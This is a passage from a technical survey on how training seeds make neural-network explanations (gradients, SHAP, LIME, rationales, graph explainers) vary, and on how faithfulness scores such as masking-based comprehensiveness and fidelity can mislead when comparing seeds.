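Real data often contain near copies of a feature, though rarely exact ones. Neighbouring pixels have similar values, and words of praise tend to appear in the same reviews. When two features usually occur together, the training data do little to determine how a network divides its weight between them. Loncour and colleagues trained networks on artificial sentences in which one name or another marked the class. These sentences had no such redundancy, and the networks' explanations were almost identical.

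### Same labels, arbitrary gradients

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, prove that two classifiers can agree on every input and still have different explanations. They start with any classifier that labels inputs by the sign of a score $h(x)$, and any unrelated function $g$ that is bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable. For any $\epsilon > 0$, there is another score $\hat h$ that gives every input the same label as $h$ but has the gradient of $g$ wherever the input is more than $\epsilon/2$ from the decision boundary.

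The proof constructs $\hat h$ by shifting $g$ up in the regions that $h$ labels positive and down in the regions that it labels negative:

$$\hat h(x) = \begin{cases} g(x) - \inf g + c & \text{where } h \text{ is positive} \\ g(x) - \sup g - c & \text{where } h \text{ is negative} \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is a small positive constant. The shifts give $\hat h$ the right sign everywhere, and adding a constant doesn't change a gradient. The two pieces don't meet at the boundary, so Black and colleagues shrink $\hat h$ steadily to zero inside the thin strip around the boundary. The gradient of $\hat h$ differs from that of $g$ only in this strip.

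For example, let the label depend only on the sign of $x_1$, and let $g$ be $\sin x_2$. With $c = 0.1$, the new score is $\sin x_2 + 1.1$ where $x_1$ is positive and $\sin x_2 - 1.1$ where it is negative. Outside the strip, the gradient is $(0, \cos x_2)$. A gradient explanation would give all the importance to $x_2$, which does not affect any label.

The theorem applies to explainers that use the score. An explainer that used only the labels would get the same labels from both classifiers and, with the same explainer seed, would produce identical explanations. The theorem also doesn't show that training ever produces such a pair.

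Black and colleagues trained 500 networks with different seeds on each of five tabular datasets. They measured the similarity of two plain-gradient explanations as the share of top five features they had in common. As a baseline, they compared a single network's explanations of different inputs.

| Dataset | Same input, two seeds | Different inputs, one network | Test inputs on which any two of 24 networks disagreed |
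|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 27% | 20% | 57% |
| Seizure (brain recordings) | 12% | 14% | 6% |
| Warfarin (drug dosage) | 67% | 37% | 10% |
| Taiwanese Credit | 76% | 55% | 8% |
| Adult (income) | 83% | 46% | 9% |

The most striking result is on Seizure, where two networks' explanations of the same recording had less in common than one network's explanations of different recordings, even though all 24 networks agreed on the label for 94% of recordings. The features are 178 readings from a time series, and neighbouring readings probably contain much the same information, so this may be a larger version of the lender's example. The low overlap on German Credit is harder to interpret because the networks often disagreed about the label, and the comparison includes those inputs.

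How often networks disagree about labels poorly predicts how much their explanations differ. The Adult networks disagreed on more inputs than the Seizure networks, yet their explanations overlapped about seven times as much. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (Ley, Tang and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work by Brunet and colleagues that reached the same conclusion and found that a model's uncertainty is also an unreliable predictor.

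Fixing the seed wouldn't make the explanations reproducible either. When Black and colleagues left out a single training example instead of changing the seed, the overlap was 25% on Seizure, 49% on German Credit, and about 90% on the other three tabular datasets.

### Implementation invariance

Zafar and colleagues cited implementation invariance against explainers whose results changed with the seed. In symbols, with $f$ and $f'$ for the output functions of two networks and $E$ for an explainer, the axiom is:

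$$f(x) = f'(x) \ \text{ for all } x \quad \Longrightarrow \quad E(f, x) = E(f', x) \ \text{ for all } x$$

Swapping two hidden units of a network, along with their connections, reorders the weights but doesn't change the function the network computes. An explanation that changed after the swap would depend on the order of the units, which doesn't affect any prediction.

Near-equivalent classifiers don't satisfy the axiom's condition. They agree on labels, which is weaker than agreeing on outputs, and only on the inputs that someone compared. Models A and B match more closely than any real pair, since they give identical scores to every applicant in the data, but the axiom doesn't cover them because they would score an applicant with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$ differently. Gradients depend on such inputs, as they measure the effect of changing one feature while the others stay fixed. LIME and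 KernelSHAP also create such inputs by changing some features without changing others that normally vary with them.

Equally accurate classifiers can still label many texts differently. *A Question on the Explainability of Large Language Models* (Bogaert and Standaert, 2024) uses a significance test on 1,000 texts to decide which CamemBERT networks are equally accurate. At an accuracy of about 96%, the test allows a gap of up to 1.2 percentage points. Even two networks with exactly the same accuracy could each misclassify a different 40 texts and so disagree on 80. Explaining only texts that all the networks label the same way removes these disagreements, but the networks can still respond differently to altered copies of those texts.

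An explainer can thus satisfy the axiom and still give a different explanation for every seed. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand make this point in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* about black-box methods, which ignore how a network implements its function. Their explanations can still vary because the seed affects which function the network learns.

### Signal and noise in image explanations

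Woerl and colleagues measured how much of an image explanation comes from the seed. In their main experiment, they trained 30 networks of a standard design, ResNet18, on photographs from ten categories. Accuracy ranged from 87.4 to 89.1%. For each photograph, they computed the average heatmap $\mu$ over the networks and the standard deviation $\sigma$ at each pixel, and then the ratio

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}.$$

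A signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) below 1 means that heatmaps vary between seeds by more than the size of the average heatmap. For plain gradients the ratio was 0.59, so the variation was about 70% larger than the average. On one photograph of a golf ball, the area highlighted by a single network's gradient barely overlapped with the area highlighted in the average heatmap. That example was picked by hand for its variability, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

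More elaborate methods didn't solve the problem. On the same networks, the ratio was 0.70 for Integrated Gradients, 1.00 for LIME and only 0.39 for SHAP. GradCAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from one of the network's internal layers, scored 2.36 at the top layer and 1.17 at an intermediate one. Part of GradCAM's advantage may come from its low resolution, since a coarse map leaves out fine detail that could vary.

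SHAP's low ratio doesn't make it a bad explainer. Woerl and colleagues suggest that a method that identifies the features a particular network relies on will also pick up more of that network's peculiarities. If they are right, choosing an explainer for its stability across seeds could mean choosing a less faithful one.

Random choices other than the starting weights also added noise. When the team gave all the networks the same starting weights and let the other random choices vary, the ratio for plain gradients rose only from 0.69 to 0.83. Even that increase may overstate the improvement, because any effect of the shared starting weights would appear in every heatmap and so count as signal.

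The network's design also affected the ratio. In a separate experiment on small pictures of clothing, the team trained 20 networks for each combination of depth, width and type of layer. Wider networks had higher ratios and deeper ones had lower. Adding nonlinear layers reduced the ratio sharply. The simplest networks, whose training problem is convex, had by far the highest ratios.

A convex training problem has no separate local minima, but it can have many equally good solutions. In the lender's linear model, which is convex, every pair of weights that adds up to 1 is equally good, so the seed still determines the explanation. The seed stops mattering only when there is a single best solution that training reliably finds, as with the logistic regression on news and opinion articles.

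### Is the variation a defect?

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, argue that explanations should differ when models work differently, a principle they call model relativism. They want to use explanations to choose between models with similar predictions, for instance to reject one that relies on a protected attribute such as sex. An explainer that gave models A and B the same explanation would be useless for this. They also object to scoring explanations against a fixed ground truth, because this rewards an explainer for giving the same answer whatever the model does.

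They also propose a principle of on-manifold evaluation, under which explanations shouldn't depend on how a model treats inputs unlike the real data. Otherwise, a lender could build a model that discriminates against real applicants but not on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, and the explanations wouldn't show the discrimination.

The two principles conflict for models A and B. Model relativism requires different explanations because the models use different features, but on-manifold evaluation requires the same explanation because the models behave differently only on inputs that never occur.

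The conflict also affects AXE, Rawal and colleagues' proposed score for judging explanations. AXE measures how well a nearest-neighbour classifier can predict the model's output from only the features that an explanation ranks highest. An explanation of model A that named only $x_2$ would get a perfect score, because $x_2$ equals $x_1$ throughout the data, even though model A ignores $x_2$. If $x_1$ were the applicant's sex and $x_2$ a perfect proxy for it, AXE could not show which one the model used. Rawal and colleagues report that AXE detected disguised discrimination with a 100% success rate, but a near-perfect proxy would be a harder test.

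Ley and colleagues take the perspective of the person affected by the decision and treat the variation as a problem. They worry that a lender who periodically retrains a model will give inconsistent explanations and lose people's trust. The harm depends on the features. An applicant loses nothing by hearing "monthly salary" one year and "annual salary" the next. But suppose $x_1$ is savings, $x_2$ is years in the same job, and the two happen to rise together in the data. An applicant whom model A rejects might build up savings and reapply after the lender has retrained with a new seed and switched to model B, which ignores savings.

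Scientists have a different reason to want explanations that don't depend on the seed. Woerl and colleagues describe researchers who train a classifier to predict from tissue images how a tumour will respond to treatment, then use its heatmaps to find which tissue features matter. The network is only an instrument in such a study, and anything that varies with its seed has nothing to do with tumours. Woerl and colleagues conclude that some of the individual heatmaps must be incomplete, though not that they are wrong. Model A's explanation is incomplete because it leaves out $x_2$, which predicts the outcome equally well.

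Bogaert and Standaert go further and call an explanation of a single network arbitrary, because nothing favours that network over its equivalents. This is right if the explanation is supposed to tell readers about news and opinion writing, but wrong if a newspaper is already using that network to sort articles. Even if the choice of network was arbitrary, an explanation can still be right or wrong about how that network works.

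### When explanations have to agree

*Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Ni and colleagues) gives conditions under which two classifiers must share an explanation. The two classifiers are a graph network and a surrogate, a second network trained to stand in for it. The argument relies only on the two networks' error rates, so it would apply equally well to two networks trained from different seeds.

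An explanation function $\Psi$ picks out a subgraph $\Psi(G)$ of each graph $G$. For a task with two labels, the proposition requires four things:

- **Sufficiency:** once the subgraph is known, the rest of the graph adds almost no information about the label. The subgraph must also be small on average.
- **Stability:** if a graph $g'$ contains $\Psi(g)$, then $\Psi(g') = \Psi(g)$.
- **Uniqueness:** only one function, $\Psi^*$, satisfies the conditions of sufficiency and stability.
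- **Accuracy:** both classifiers have error rates close to the Bayes error, the lowest that any classifier could achieve.

Under these conditions, Chen and colleagues conclude, $\Psi^*$ explains both classifiers with probability 1.

Redundant evidence violates uniqueness. In the lender's data, $x_1$ and $x_2$ each carry all the information about the label. Redundancy can also make stability impossible. Suppose that either of two chemical groups, P or Q, is enough to make a molecule toxic. The explanation is P for a molecule with only P, and Q for a molecule with only Q. A molecule with both groups contains both of these subgraphs, so stability would require its explanation to be P alone and also Q alone. Chen and colleagues defend the stability condition by arguing that adding irrelevant structure shouldn't change an explanation. That is reasonable, but the formal condition also applies when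 the added structure is relevant.

The proof also seems to have a gap. It shows that each classifier has some explanation function that accounts for its predictions, then concludes that this function must be $\Psi^*$. But the uniqueness condition is about explanations of the true labels. If a classifier makes even a few mistakes, the proof doesn't rule out that another function explains its predictions. This gap disappears if both classifiers are perfect, because their predictions then match the labels.

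Real tasks probably rarely meet all four conditions. The sentences in which "John" or "James" revealed the class nearly meet them, but ordinary reviews, photographs and molecules often contain several clues to the same label. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, average test accuracy was between 75 and 93%, and explanations of the original and surrogate networks had an average Jaccard similarity of 73 to 82%.

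### Averaging over seeds

One way to reduce the effect of the seed is to train several networks and average their explanations. If the explanations of any two networks have correlation $r$, the averages over two separate groups of $n$ networks have correlation

$$R_n = \frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

| Correlation between single networks | Groups of 10 | Groups of 20 | Groups of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
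| 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The signal-to-noise ratios that Woerl and colleagues found for plain gradients and SHAP on photographs correspond to correlations of roughly 0.25 and 0.10. They state that averaging over 50 networks improves the ratio sevenfold. They calculated this figure from the rule that noise falls with the square root of the number of networks, and did not measure it separately. For plain gradients, it would raise the ratio from 0.59 to about 4.

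They add that averaging brings every method's ratio well above 1, which looks optimistic for SHAP. SHAP's lowest ratio was 0.25, with an older network design on another set of images. With only 30 networks, heatmaps of pure noise would have a ratio of about $1/\sqrt{30} = 0.18$, because random values don't cancel completely. Correcting for this lowers SHAP's ratio from 0.25 to about 0.17, and averaging over 50 networks would then raise it to only 1.2.

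Text explanations are about as noisy as image gradients. For 100 CamemBERT networks, Bogaert and Standaert found a signal-to-noise ratio of around 0.25 on their example texts. They divide variances rather than standard deviations, so this equals about 0.5 on the scale Woerl and colleagues use. As they averaged explanations over more networks, the average spread over more words and became flatter, which they interpret as a loss of signal.

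Most of the contrast between words that disappears when we average explanations over networks is probably noise. Let $S$ be the variance between words in the true average, and $N$ the variance that the seed adds to each word. An average over $n$ networks then has an expected variance between words of $S + N/n$. If $N = 4S$, that is $5S$ for one network and $1.04S$ for 100. About four fifths of the variance in a single network's explanation then comes from the seed, which is why it looks sharper than the average.

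A more serious objection is that the average explains a different model. For plain gradients, this is literally true:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla f_j(x) = \nabla\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f_j(x)\right)$$

The left side is the average explanation, and the right side is the explanation of an ensemble that averages the networks' outputs. The same holds for Integrated Gradients and for exact SHAP values. In the lender's case, averaging the explanations of models A and B gives (0.5, 0.5), which is correct for model C and wrong for both A and B. A lender that used model A but sent applicants the averaged explanation would wrongly tell them that $x_2$ counted.

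The objection no longer applies if the lender uses the ensemble to make its decisions. Black and colleagues propose a selective ensemble, in which the networks vote and the ensemble gives a label only if the majority is statistically significant. At the usual 5% level, ten networks need at least nine votes for the same label. Five networks can never reach significance, because even a unanimous vote has a p-value of 0.0625. Ensembles of five abstained on every input. With 20 networks, the abstention rate was between 1.4% and 3.6% on six datasets and 16.5% on German Credit. The labels that the selective ensembles gave never contradicted one another on the test data.

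Ordinary ensembles also made explanations more consistent, on average doubling their agreement on the main measures. Selective ensembles increased agreement further where they often abstained, as on German Credit, but part of that gain comes from leaving out the inputs on which the networks disagree. Watson and colleagues found much smaller gains from ensembles, probably because their measure is very sensitive to small differences.

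The computation needed to train an ensemble is a bigger obstacle for large networks. Ley and colleagues trained 1,000 small networks on each of five financial datasets, varying only the starting weights, and found that plain ensembles often needed many networks to align their explanations. They tested two ways of adding members that take less computation. One copies each trained network and adds a little random noise to the weights of a layer. The other finds a curve between the weights of two trained networks along which the loss stays almost constant, and uses points on the curve as new networks. Combining the two gave up to a fivefold improvement over plain ensembling with the same number of trained networks, without lowering test accuracy. Both methods still change the model, so the lender would have to use the enlarged ensemble for its decisions as well.

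Averaging removes only the variation from random choices in training. Woerl and colleagues warn that the effects of the architecture and the training settings remain, along with any shortcomings of the explainer.

An average can also hide why the explanations differed. A mean of (0.5, 0.5) could come from 50 copies of model C, or from 25 copies each of models A and B. The individual explanations distinguish the two cases. In the lender's linear model, the two weights add up to 1, so when one rises across seeds, the other falls by the same amount, which is a sign that the features can substitute for each other. Bogaert and Standaert suggest that in text, too, some of the variance they count as noise might correspond to different viewpoints, like those of human annotators who disagree about which words make an article an opinion piece.

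## Poor initialisation and the spread of faithfulness scores

A poor initialisation is a classifier seed whose run gives much worse explanations than those from most other seeds. The cause could be the starting weights, as the name suggests, or the data order or dropout, which the seed also fixes. Researchers usually notice a poor seed by its low faithfulness score, but a low score doesn't always mean the explanation is bad, because most faithfulness scores also depend on how the classifier responds to inputs with parts removed.

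### Scores from damaged inputs

In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) discuss a film-review excerpt, "The beautiful images and solemn words". A classifier labels it positive, and Integrated Gradients ranks "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" as the most important words. They removed the words in ranked order, either by masking them (replacing each with a placeholder for an unknown word) or by deleting them.

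| Words removed so far | Probability of "positive", masking | Probability of "positive", deleting |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| beautiful | 97.6% | 98.6% |
| beautiful, images | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| beautiful, images, solemn | 71.7% | 88.0% |
| the same and "the" | 86.0% | 94.2% |
| the same, "the" and "and" | 94.8% | 94.6% |

The ranking looks sensible, and the probability falls as the top three words are masked, but then it rises again. With every word masked except "words", the classifier is almost 95% confident that the review is positive. The label never flips, so the explanation gets the worst possible score for share removed, 100%. Comprehensiveness is 0.27 for the top three words with masking, but 0.11 for the same three with deletion. With masking, it is only 0.04 for the top five, so adding two words to the rationale makes its score far worse.

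Classifiers are trained on complete texts. Near-equivalent classifiers agree on those, but nothing in training makes them agree on a row of placeholders. Crothers and colleagues checked how far masked texts lie from the training data by comparing the network's internal representations before and after masking. Their film-review sentences averaged 12 tokens, and masking just two important ones moved the representations far outside the region that the training data occupy. The representations of Wikipedia comments, which averaged 97 tokens, moved less per masked token, but changing the comments' predicted labels took much more masking.

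Another weakness of scores based on probabilities is that they depend on how confident the classifier is. Suppose a network computes a number $z$ and converts it into a probability with the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$. If $z$ is 2 for a full review and −1 without the rationale, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.27, and comprehensiveness is 0.61. Doubling $z$ for every input raises comprehensiveness to 0.86, although the network still gives every text the same label, with or without words removed, and a gradient method still ranks the words identically. A seed that only makes the network more confident can therefore improve the score without improving any explanation.

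### Labels that never flip

Crothers and colleagues compared a BERT and a RoBERTa classifier on each of four tasks. The table gives the BERT figure first. Macro F1 measures how well a classifier predicts, weighting each class equally.

| Texts | Macro F1 | Average share masked | Texts whose label never flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 91.0 / 92.0 | 50.9% / 54.5% | 35.0% / 35.5% |
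| Wikipedia comments (toxic or not) | 90.3 / 90.7 | 69.6% / 88.2% | 9.0% / 86.0% |
| News-site comments (toxic or not) | 83.6 / 83.0 | 89.7% / 95.0% | 88.0% / 94.0% |
| Tweets on climate change | 65.0 / 74.6 | 32.2% / 27.8% | 5.5% / 14.0% |

The two classifiers predict almost equally well on the Wikipedia comments and use the same explainer, yet their scores differ by nearly 19 points. Most of the gap comes from comments whose label never flipped, because each counts as 100% however good its explanation is. Leaving those comments out reverses the result. If both columns describe the same comments, the average share masked among comments that flipped was about 67% for BERT and 16% for RoBERTa.

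A simple account fits these figures, although Crothers and colleagues didn't test it. Every classifier gives some label to a fully masked text. A text that starts with the other label has to flip at some point during masking, but one that starts with the same label may never flip. About 91% of the Wikipedia comments are harmless. If BERT labels a fully masked comment "toxic", only the 9% of comments that it calls toxic can avoid flipping, and the observed share was 9%. If RoBERTa labels it "harmless", up to 91% can, and the observed share was 86%. On this account, the score depends mainly on how each network labels a fully masked text, which no training example determines.

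These are differences between encoders, so they do not measure the size of a seed effect. Crothers and colleagues describe the behaviour on masked texts as specific to the initialisation, but they rely on Zafar and colleagues for that claim and used fixed seeds themselves. Their adversarial training experiments show how much the score can change within one architecture and task. They retrained RoBERTa on news-site comments that included texts altered to fool a classifier. On ordinary comments, the average share masked fell from 95% to between 13 and 40%, depending on how the training texts had been altered. The retraining also changed the data and settings, so this drop is not a seed effect either.

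Comparing each score with the score of a random word order on the same classifier would help only partly, because the classifier still limits how far an explanation can outscore the random order. If a comment's label never flips, no explanation of it can do better than the random order. This is true of 86% of comments for the RoBERTa classifier, so even a perfect explanation could lead the random order by at most 14 points. For BERT the limit is 91 points.

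Crothers and colleagues conclude that masking scores can rank explanations of one classifier but shouldn't be used to rank classifiers. Picking the seed with the best score ranks classifiers, because each seed produces a different one. They also point out that the RoBERTa result may be a strength, since deleting words from a polite comment shouldn't make it toxic. A seed with a very low score could therefore produce the most robust network of the group.

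### When training fails

Some seeds are poor in an obvious way. In the fine-tuning experiments by Dodge and colleagues, some runs did little better than guessing the most common label. Suppose that one seed leads to a network that gives every film review a 0.6 probability of being positive, whatever the text. Its faithfulness scores follow directly from the definitions:

| Score | Value | Verdict |
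|---|---|---|
| Share removed | 100% | worst possible |
| Comprehensiveness | 0 | no effect from removing the rationale |
| Sufficiency | 0 | same as a perfect rationale |
| Fidelity of the rule "always positive" | 1 | perfect |

A researcher who chose among seeds by sufficiency or rule fidelity alone could end up with the failed network. Its scores are correct, since "always positive" is a complete description of this classifier, but they are high because the classifier is trivial. Complete failures are easy to catch from accuracy. A partly failed network that ignores most of its input, but is still more accurate than always predicting the majority label, would gain some of the same advantage and be harder to notice.

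### Selectors that collapse

Training a selector and a predictor together, as in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, can fail in a distinct way because the updates to the selector are noisy. Training estimates these updates from samples of the selector's random choices, and a long text has an enormous number of possible selections.

*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* measured this variation across five seeds. On film-review sentences, the joint method's macro F1 averaged 0.71 (range 0.49 to 0.83) when it had to select one continuous passage, and 0.74 (range 0.47 to 0.84) when it could select separate words. The two classes are nearly equal in size, so 0.49 is about what guessing would give. The method was more stable on news topics, where the corresponding ranges were 0.85 to 0.89 and 0.90 to 0.92.

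These figures describe predictions, not faithfulness. The predictor receives only the selected words, so every run is faithful in the sense that no other words influenced the label, but runs differ in whether the selected words were useful.

The paper's alternative, FRESH, trains one network on full texts to supply importance scores, takes the top-scoring words as the rationale, and trains a separate network to predict from rationales alone. With attention weights as the importance scores, FRESH averaged 0.81 on the same sentences, with a range of 0.80 to 0.82. The joint method's best run scored 0.84, so a comparison of best runs would have favoured the joint method despite its lower average and near-random failures.

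In the same experiments, jointly trained selectors tended to degenerate, selecting either the whole text or nothing. Both outcomes distort the standard scores. If the rationale is the whole text, keeping only the rationale changes nothing, so sufficiency is exactly 0, which is normally a perfect result. Comprehensiveness will usually look good too, because removing the rationale leaves an empty text. If the selector picks nothing, comprehensiveness is 0 and sufficiency depends on how the predictor handles an empty text. A degenerate selector may therefore get the best faithfulness score of all the seeds.

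Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, describe a clear case of a poor seed. Their model splits a document into sentences and makes a separate prediction from each one, together with the question. It also makes a prediction from the question alone. The highest output for candidate $i$ serves as its confidence $c_i$, and training minimises a weighted sum of the losses $\ell_i$:

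$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{c_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/\tau}}$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour the most confident candidate. At test time, the model predicts from that candidate alone, and the sentence in it is the rationale. The same parameters therefore select the candidate and make the prediction. This creates a feedback loop in which a candidate with a small early lead in confidence gets more weight, so training improves the prediction from it more, which can increase its lead.

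They trained the model with three seeds on MultiRC, a dataset of reading passages with questions and proposed answers. The model has to decide whether each answer is true, and it isn't shown which sentences people marked as evidence.

| Seed | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Rationale precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.9% | 69.4 | 53.1% |
| 2 | 61.3% | 60.9 | 0.0% |
| 3 | 69.0% | 65.5 | 50.7% |

Rationale precision, the share of selected sentences that people had marked as evidence, averages 34.6% across the three runs, but no run scored close to that. Glockner and colleagues report a standard deviation of 24.5 points, which matches the formula that divides by the number of runs. The usual sample estimate, which divides by one less, is 30.0 points. Glockner and colleagues suspect that an "unfortunate initialization" lets the model settle too quickly on arbitrary features.

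Precision in this sense measures plausibility. All three runs are equally faithful at the level of sentences, because each prediction depends only on the candidate that the model selected. A precision of exactly zero is surprising, because people marked about 18% of the text in these passages as evidence, and a model that picked sentences at random should have hit some of it fairly often. The second run may have nearly always chosen the question-only candidate, in which case its explanation, "no sentence from the passage", would be true but useless as evidence. This possibility also fits the run's accuracy, which is only four points above the 57.2% that a model would get by always giving the more common answer.

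Even without a collapse, the rationales varied more than the predictions. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.8 points for accuracy and 4.3 for rationale precision. Training on human-marked evidence reduced the standard deviation of precision to 0.1 on FEVER and 1.1 on MultiRC, where it also raised average precision to 74.3%. But when Glockner and colleagues let the supervised model select two sentences, it often added one that it didn't seem to need for its answer. They acknowledge that such rationales may reflect the extra training goal and lose some faithfulness.

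For a later analysis, the researchers retrained the model with a new seed and used the best three seeds, so that the failed run wouldn't affect how they grouped the questions. They disclosed the replacement and kept all three original runs in the main results.

### Ten graph networks in place of one

According to Chen and colleagues, earlier studies of graph explainers commonly trained only one graph network, with a fixed seed, and then applied the explainer with ten different seeds. Chen and colleagues instead trained ten networks and applied the explainer once to each, using a new training seed and a new explainer seed every time.

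The difference between the two protocols is easiest to see with variances. Let $\sigma_C^2$ be the variance that the classifier seed adds to the score and $\sigma_E^2$ the variance that the explainer seed adds, and suppose that the two simply add up. The average of ten results then has a variance of

$$\sigma_C^2 + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{10} \ \text{ with one network}, \qquad \frac{\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_E^2}{10} \ \text{ with ten networks}.$$

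Repeating the explainer on one network does not reduce the uncertainty from the choice of network, and the spread over the ten results reflects only $\sigma_E$. If $\sigma_C$ were 0.3 and $\sigma_E$ were 0.1, a paper would show a spread of 0.1, but its average could easily be 0.3 away from the average over all networks.

The effect on PGExplainer is striking. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, introduced this method, which trains a small network to give every link in a graph a weight. The small network takes the classifier's internal representations of the two linked nodes as input:

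$$\omega_{ij} = \text{MLP}([z_i; z_j])$$

Training adjusts the explainer until the classifier's prediction on the weighted graph matches its prediction on the original. The explainer therefore depends on the classifier's seed both through the representations and through the classifier's responses to graphs with weakened links.

The score in these experiments is the AUC, which measures agreement with a known ground truth. As *DAG Matters! GFlowNets Enhanced Explainer For Graph Neural Networks* (2023) describes it, links in the true motif count as positives and the explainer's weights as predictions. An AUC of 1 means that every motif link ranks above every non-motif link, and a random order gives 0.5. The table shows averages and standard deviations from Chen and colleagues' ten runs with a graph convolutional network. The last column shows results for PGExplainer applied to their surrogate,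 a network retrained on both the original graphs and graphs with weighted links.

| Dataset | Test accuracy | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | PGExplainer on the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2motifs | 0.934 ± 0.049 | 0.515 ± 0.107 | 0.672 ± 0.326 | 0.758 ± 0.232 |
| MUTAG | 0.771 ± 0.026 | 0.707 ± 0.086 | 0.533 ± 0.272 | 0.774 ± 0.189 |
| Benzene | not compared | 0.604 ± 0.029 | 0.541 ± 0.204 | 0.662 ± 0.152 |
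| Alkane-Carbonyl | not compared | 0.650 ± 0.042 | 0.778 ± 0.237 | 0.801 ± 0.227 |
| Fluoride-Carbonyl | 0.750 ± 0.053 | 0.640 ± 0.018 | 0.784 ± 0.031 | 0.802 ± 0.020 |

Unlike the other datasets, which contain molecules, BA-2motifs consists of 1,000 artificial graphs, each a random network with either a house-shaped motif or a ring of five nodes attached. The ten runs on BA-2motifs had a mean score of 0.672 and a standard deviation of 0.326, which is very large for a score that can't exceed 1. If $\mu$ is the mean and $a$ the lowest of the ten scores, the variance is at most $(1-\mu)(\mu-a)$. At least one run must therefore have scored below 0.39, which means it tended to rank the background links above the motif. A similar argument shows that at least one run scored above 0.8. Chen and colleagues don't list the individual scores, but five runs at 1.00 and five at 0.35 would give almost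 exactly the reported figures.

Luo and colleagues reported that PGExplainer improved on the leading earlier method by up to 24.7% in explaining graph classifiers. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, it outperformed GNNExplainer by 30% on BA-2motifs but trailed it by 25% on MUTAG. The change of protocol may have contributed to this reversal, but the papers may also differ in their networks, settings and code. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) also found PGExplainer weaker than its original results suggested, on two other artificial datasets, and cites a separate reproduction with a similar finding.

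Chen and colleagues never reran the explainer on the same network, so their results can't show how much of the spread comes from the networks. GNNExplainer's scores on MUTAG had a standard deviation of 0.086 under the same protocol, against 0.272 for PGExplainer, which suggests that differences between the networks don't make every explainer unstable. PGExplainer may amplify these differences, or its own training may be unreliable.

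Some of the low scores may also belong to explanations that correctly describe networks that learned something other than the motif. Chen and colleagues varied the weights of motif and background links separately and plotted the network's accuracy. On MUTAG, the network stayed accurate when the motif links were weak and the background links strong. They suggest that it may rely on spurious structure in the background. A faithful explanation would then get a low AUC, as in the earlier example of a network that counts links.

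On BA-2motifs, by contrast, their plot shows that the network was accurate only when motif and background links both had weights close to 1. It changed its prediction for one graph when the motif links had a weight of 0.9 and the background links 0.3, even though these weights are close to the ideal explanation and leave the motif almost intact. PGExplainer searches for explanations by running the classifier on graphs like this one, so such errors affect the explanation before anyone scores it.

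If damaged graphs cause much of the instability, the surrogate should help, because its training includes weighted graphs. With it, PGExplainer's spread shrank on all five datasets, and its average rose. But the improvement on BA-2motifs is less certain than it looks in the table. The average rose by 0.086, and the standard error of that difference would be about 0.13 if the two sets of runs were independent. Comparing results seed by seed might give a clearer answer.

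### Stable fidelity, different explanations

Explanations can also change from seed to seed while the fidelity score stays the same. In the lender's example, a rule extracted from model A could be "approve if $x_1$ is positive", and one from model B "approve if $x_2$ is positive". Both rules match both models for every applicant in the data, so fidelity is 1 with either seed, even though the reason given to an applicant depends on the seed.

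*LOGICXGNN* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which fidelity doesn't depend on the final explanation. GraphTrail, a method that extracts logical rules from a graph network, first turns recurring structures into abstract concepts and builds a formula from them. It then chooses a subgraph to represent each concept for the user. Its fidelity was 66% on Mutagenicity, a dataset of molecules, but none of the subgraphs in its explanations were chemically valid or occurred in the dataset.

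The 66% measures how well the formula over concepts matches the network. If another seed led to the same formula but different subgraphs, a user would see a different explanation with the same score. The figure is also not very high, since on a two-class task, always predicting the network's more common label would match at least 50% of the network's predictions. Geng and colleagues propose calculating fidelity from the final subgraphs or rules instead, and report that existing methods then score much lower.

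Chen and colleagues directly measured how much a fidelity score varies across seeds, using a version of fidelity meant to avoid the problem of unfamiliar inputs. On MUTAG, PGExplainer's fidelity score for removing the explanation was 0.042 ± 0.008, where higher is better, and its AUC was 0.533 ± 0.272. These two standard deviations aren't comparable, because fidelity has a much smaller range in practice. Relative to the average, fidelity varied by about 19% and AUC by 51%. On a dataset of proteins, the fidelity score was 0.010 ± 0.011, so its standard deviation was larger than its average. A small absolute spread in fidelity is therefore weak evidence that the explanations were alike, and researchers have to compare the explanations themselves to find out.

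### Finding a poor seed without a faithfulness score

Several checks can identify a suspect classifier before anyone computes its faithfulness score. The simplest is to compare its accuracy with the share of the most common label and with the accuracy of the other seeds. On MultiRC, Glockner and colleagues' failed run was 4 points above the majority share, while the other two were about 12 and 13 points above it. Reports should also give the recall for each class, which is the share of that class the network finds. Their unsupervised model found 93% of negative film reviews but only 32% of positive ones, despite balanced training data. An accuracy of about 61% would not have shown which class the model favoured.

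For removal-based scores, researchers can test how each network treats damaged inputs. They can mask every word and record the label, then mask random words in increasing numbers and record how often the label flips. Crothers and colleagues similarly count the labels that never flip, but they mask words in the order the explanation ranks them, so their count, unlike one based on random masking, partly measures the explanation. If the network from one seed labels fully masked text "toxic" and the network from another labels it "harmless", their masking scores aren't comparable, even if their accuracies are identical.

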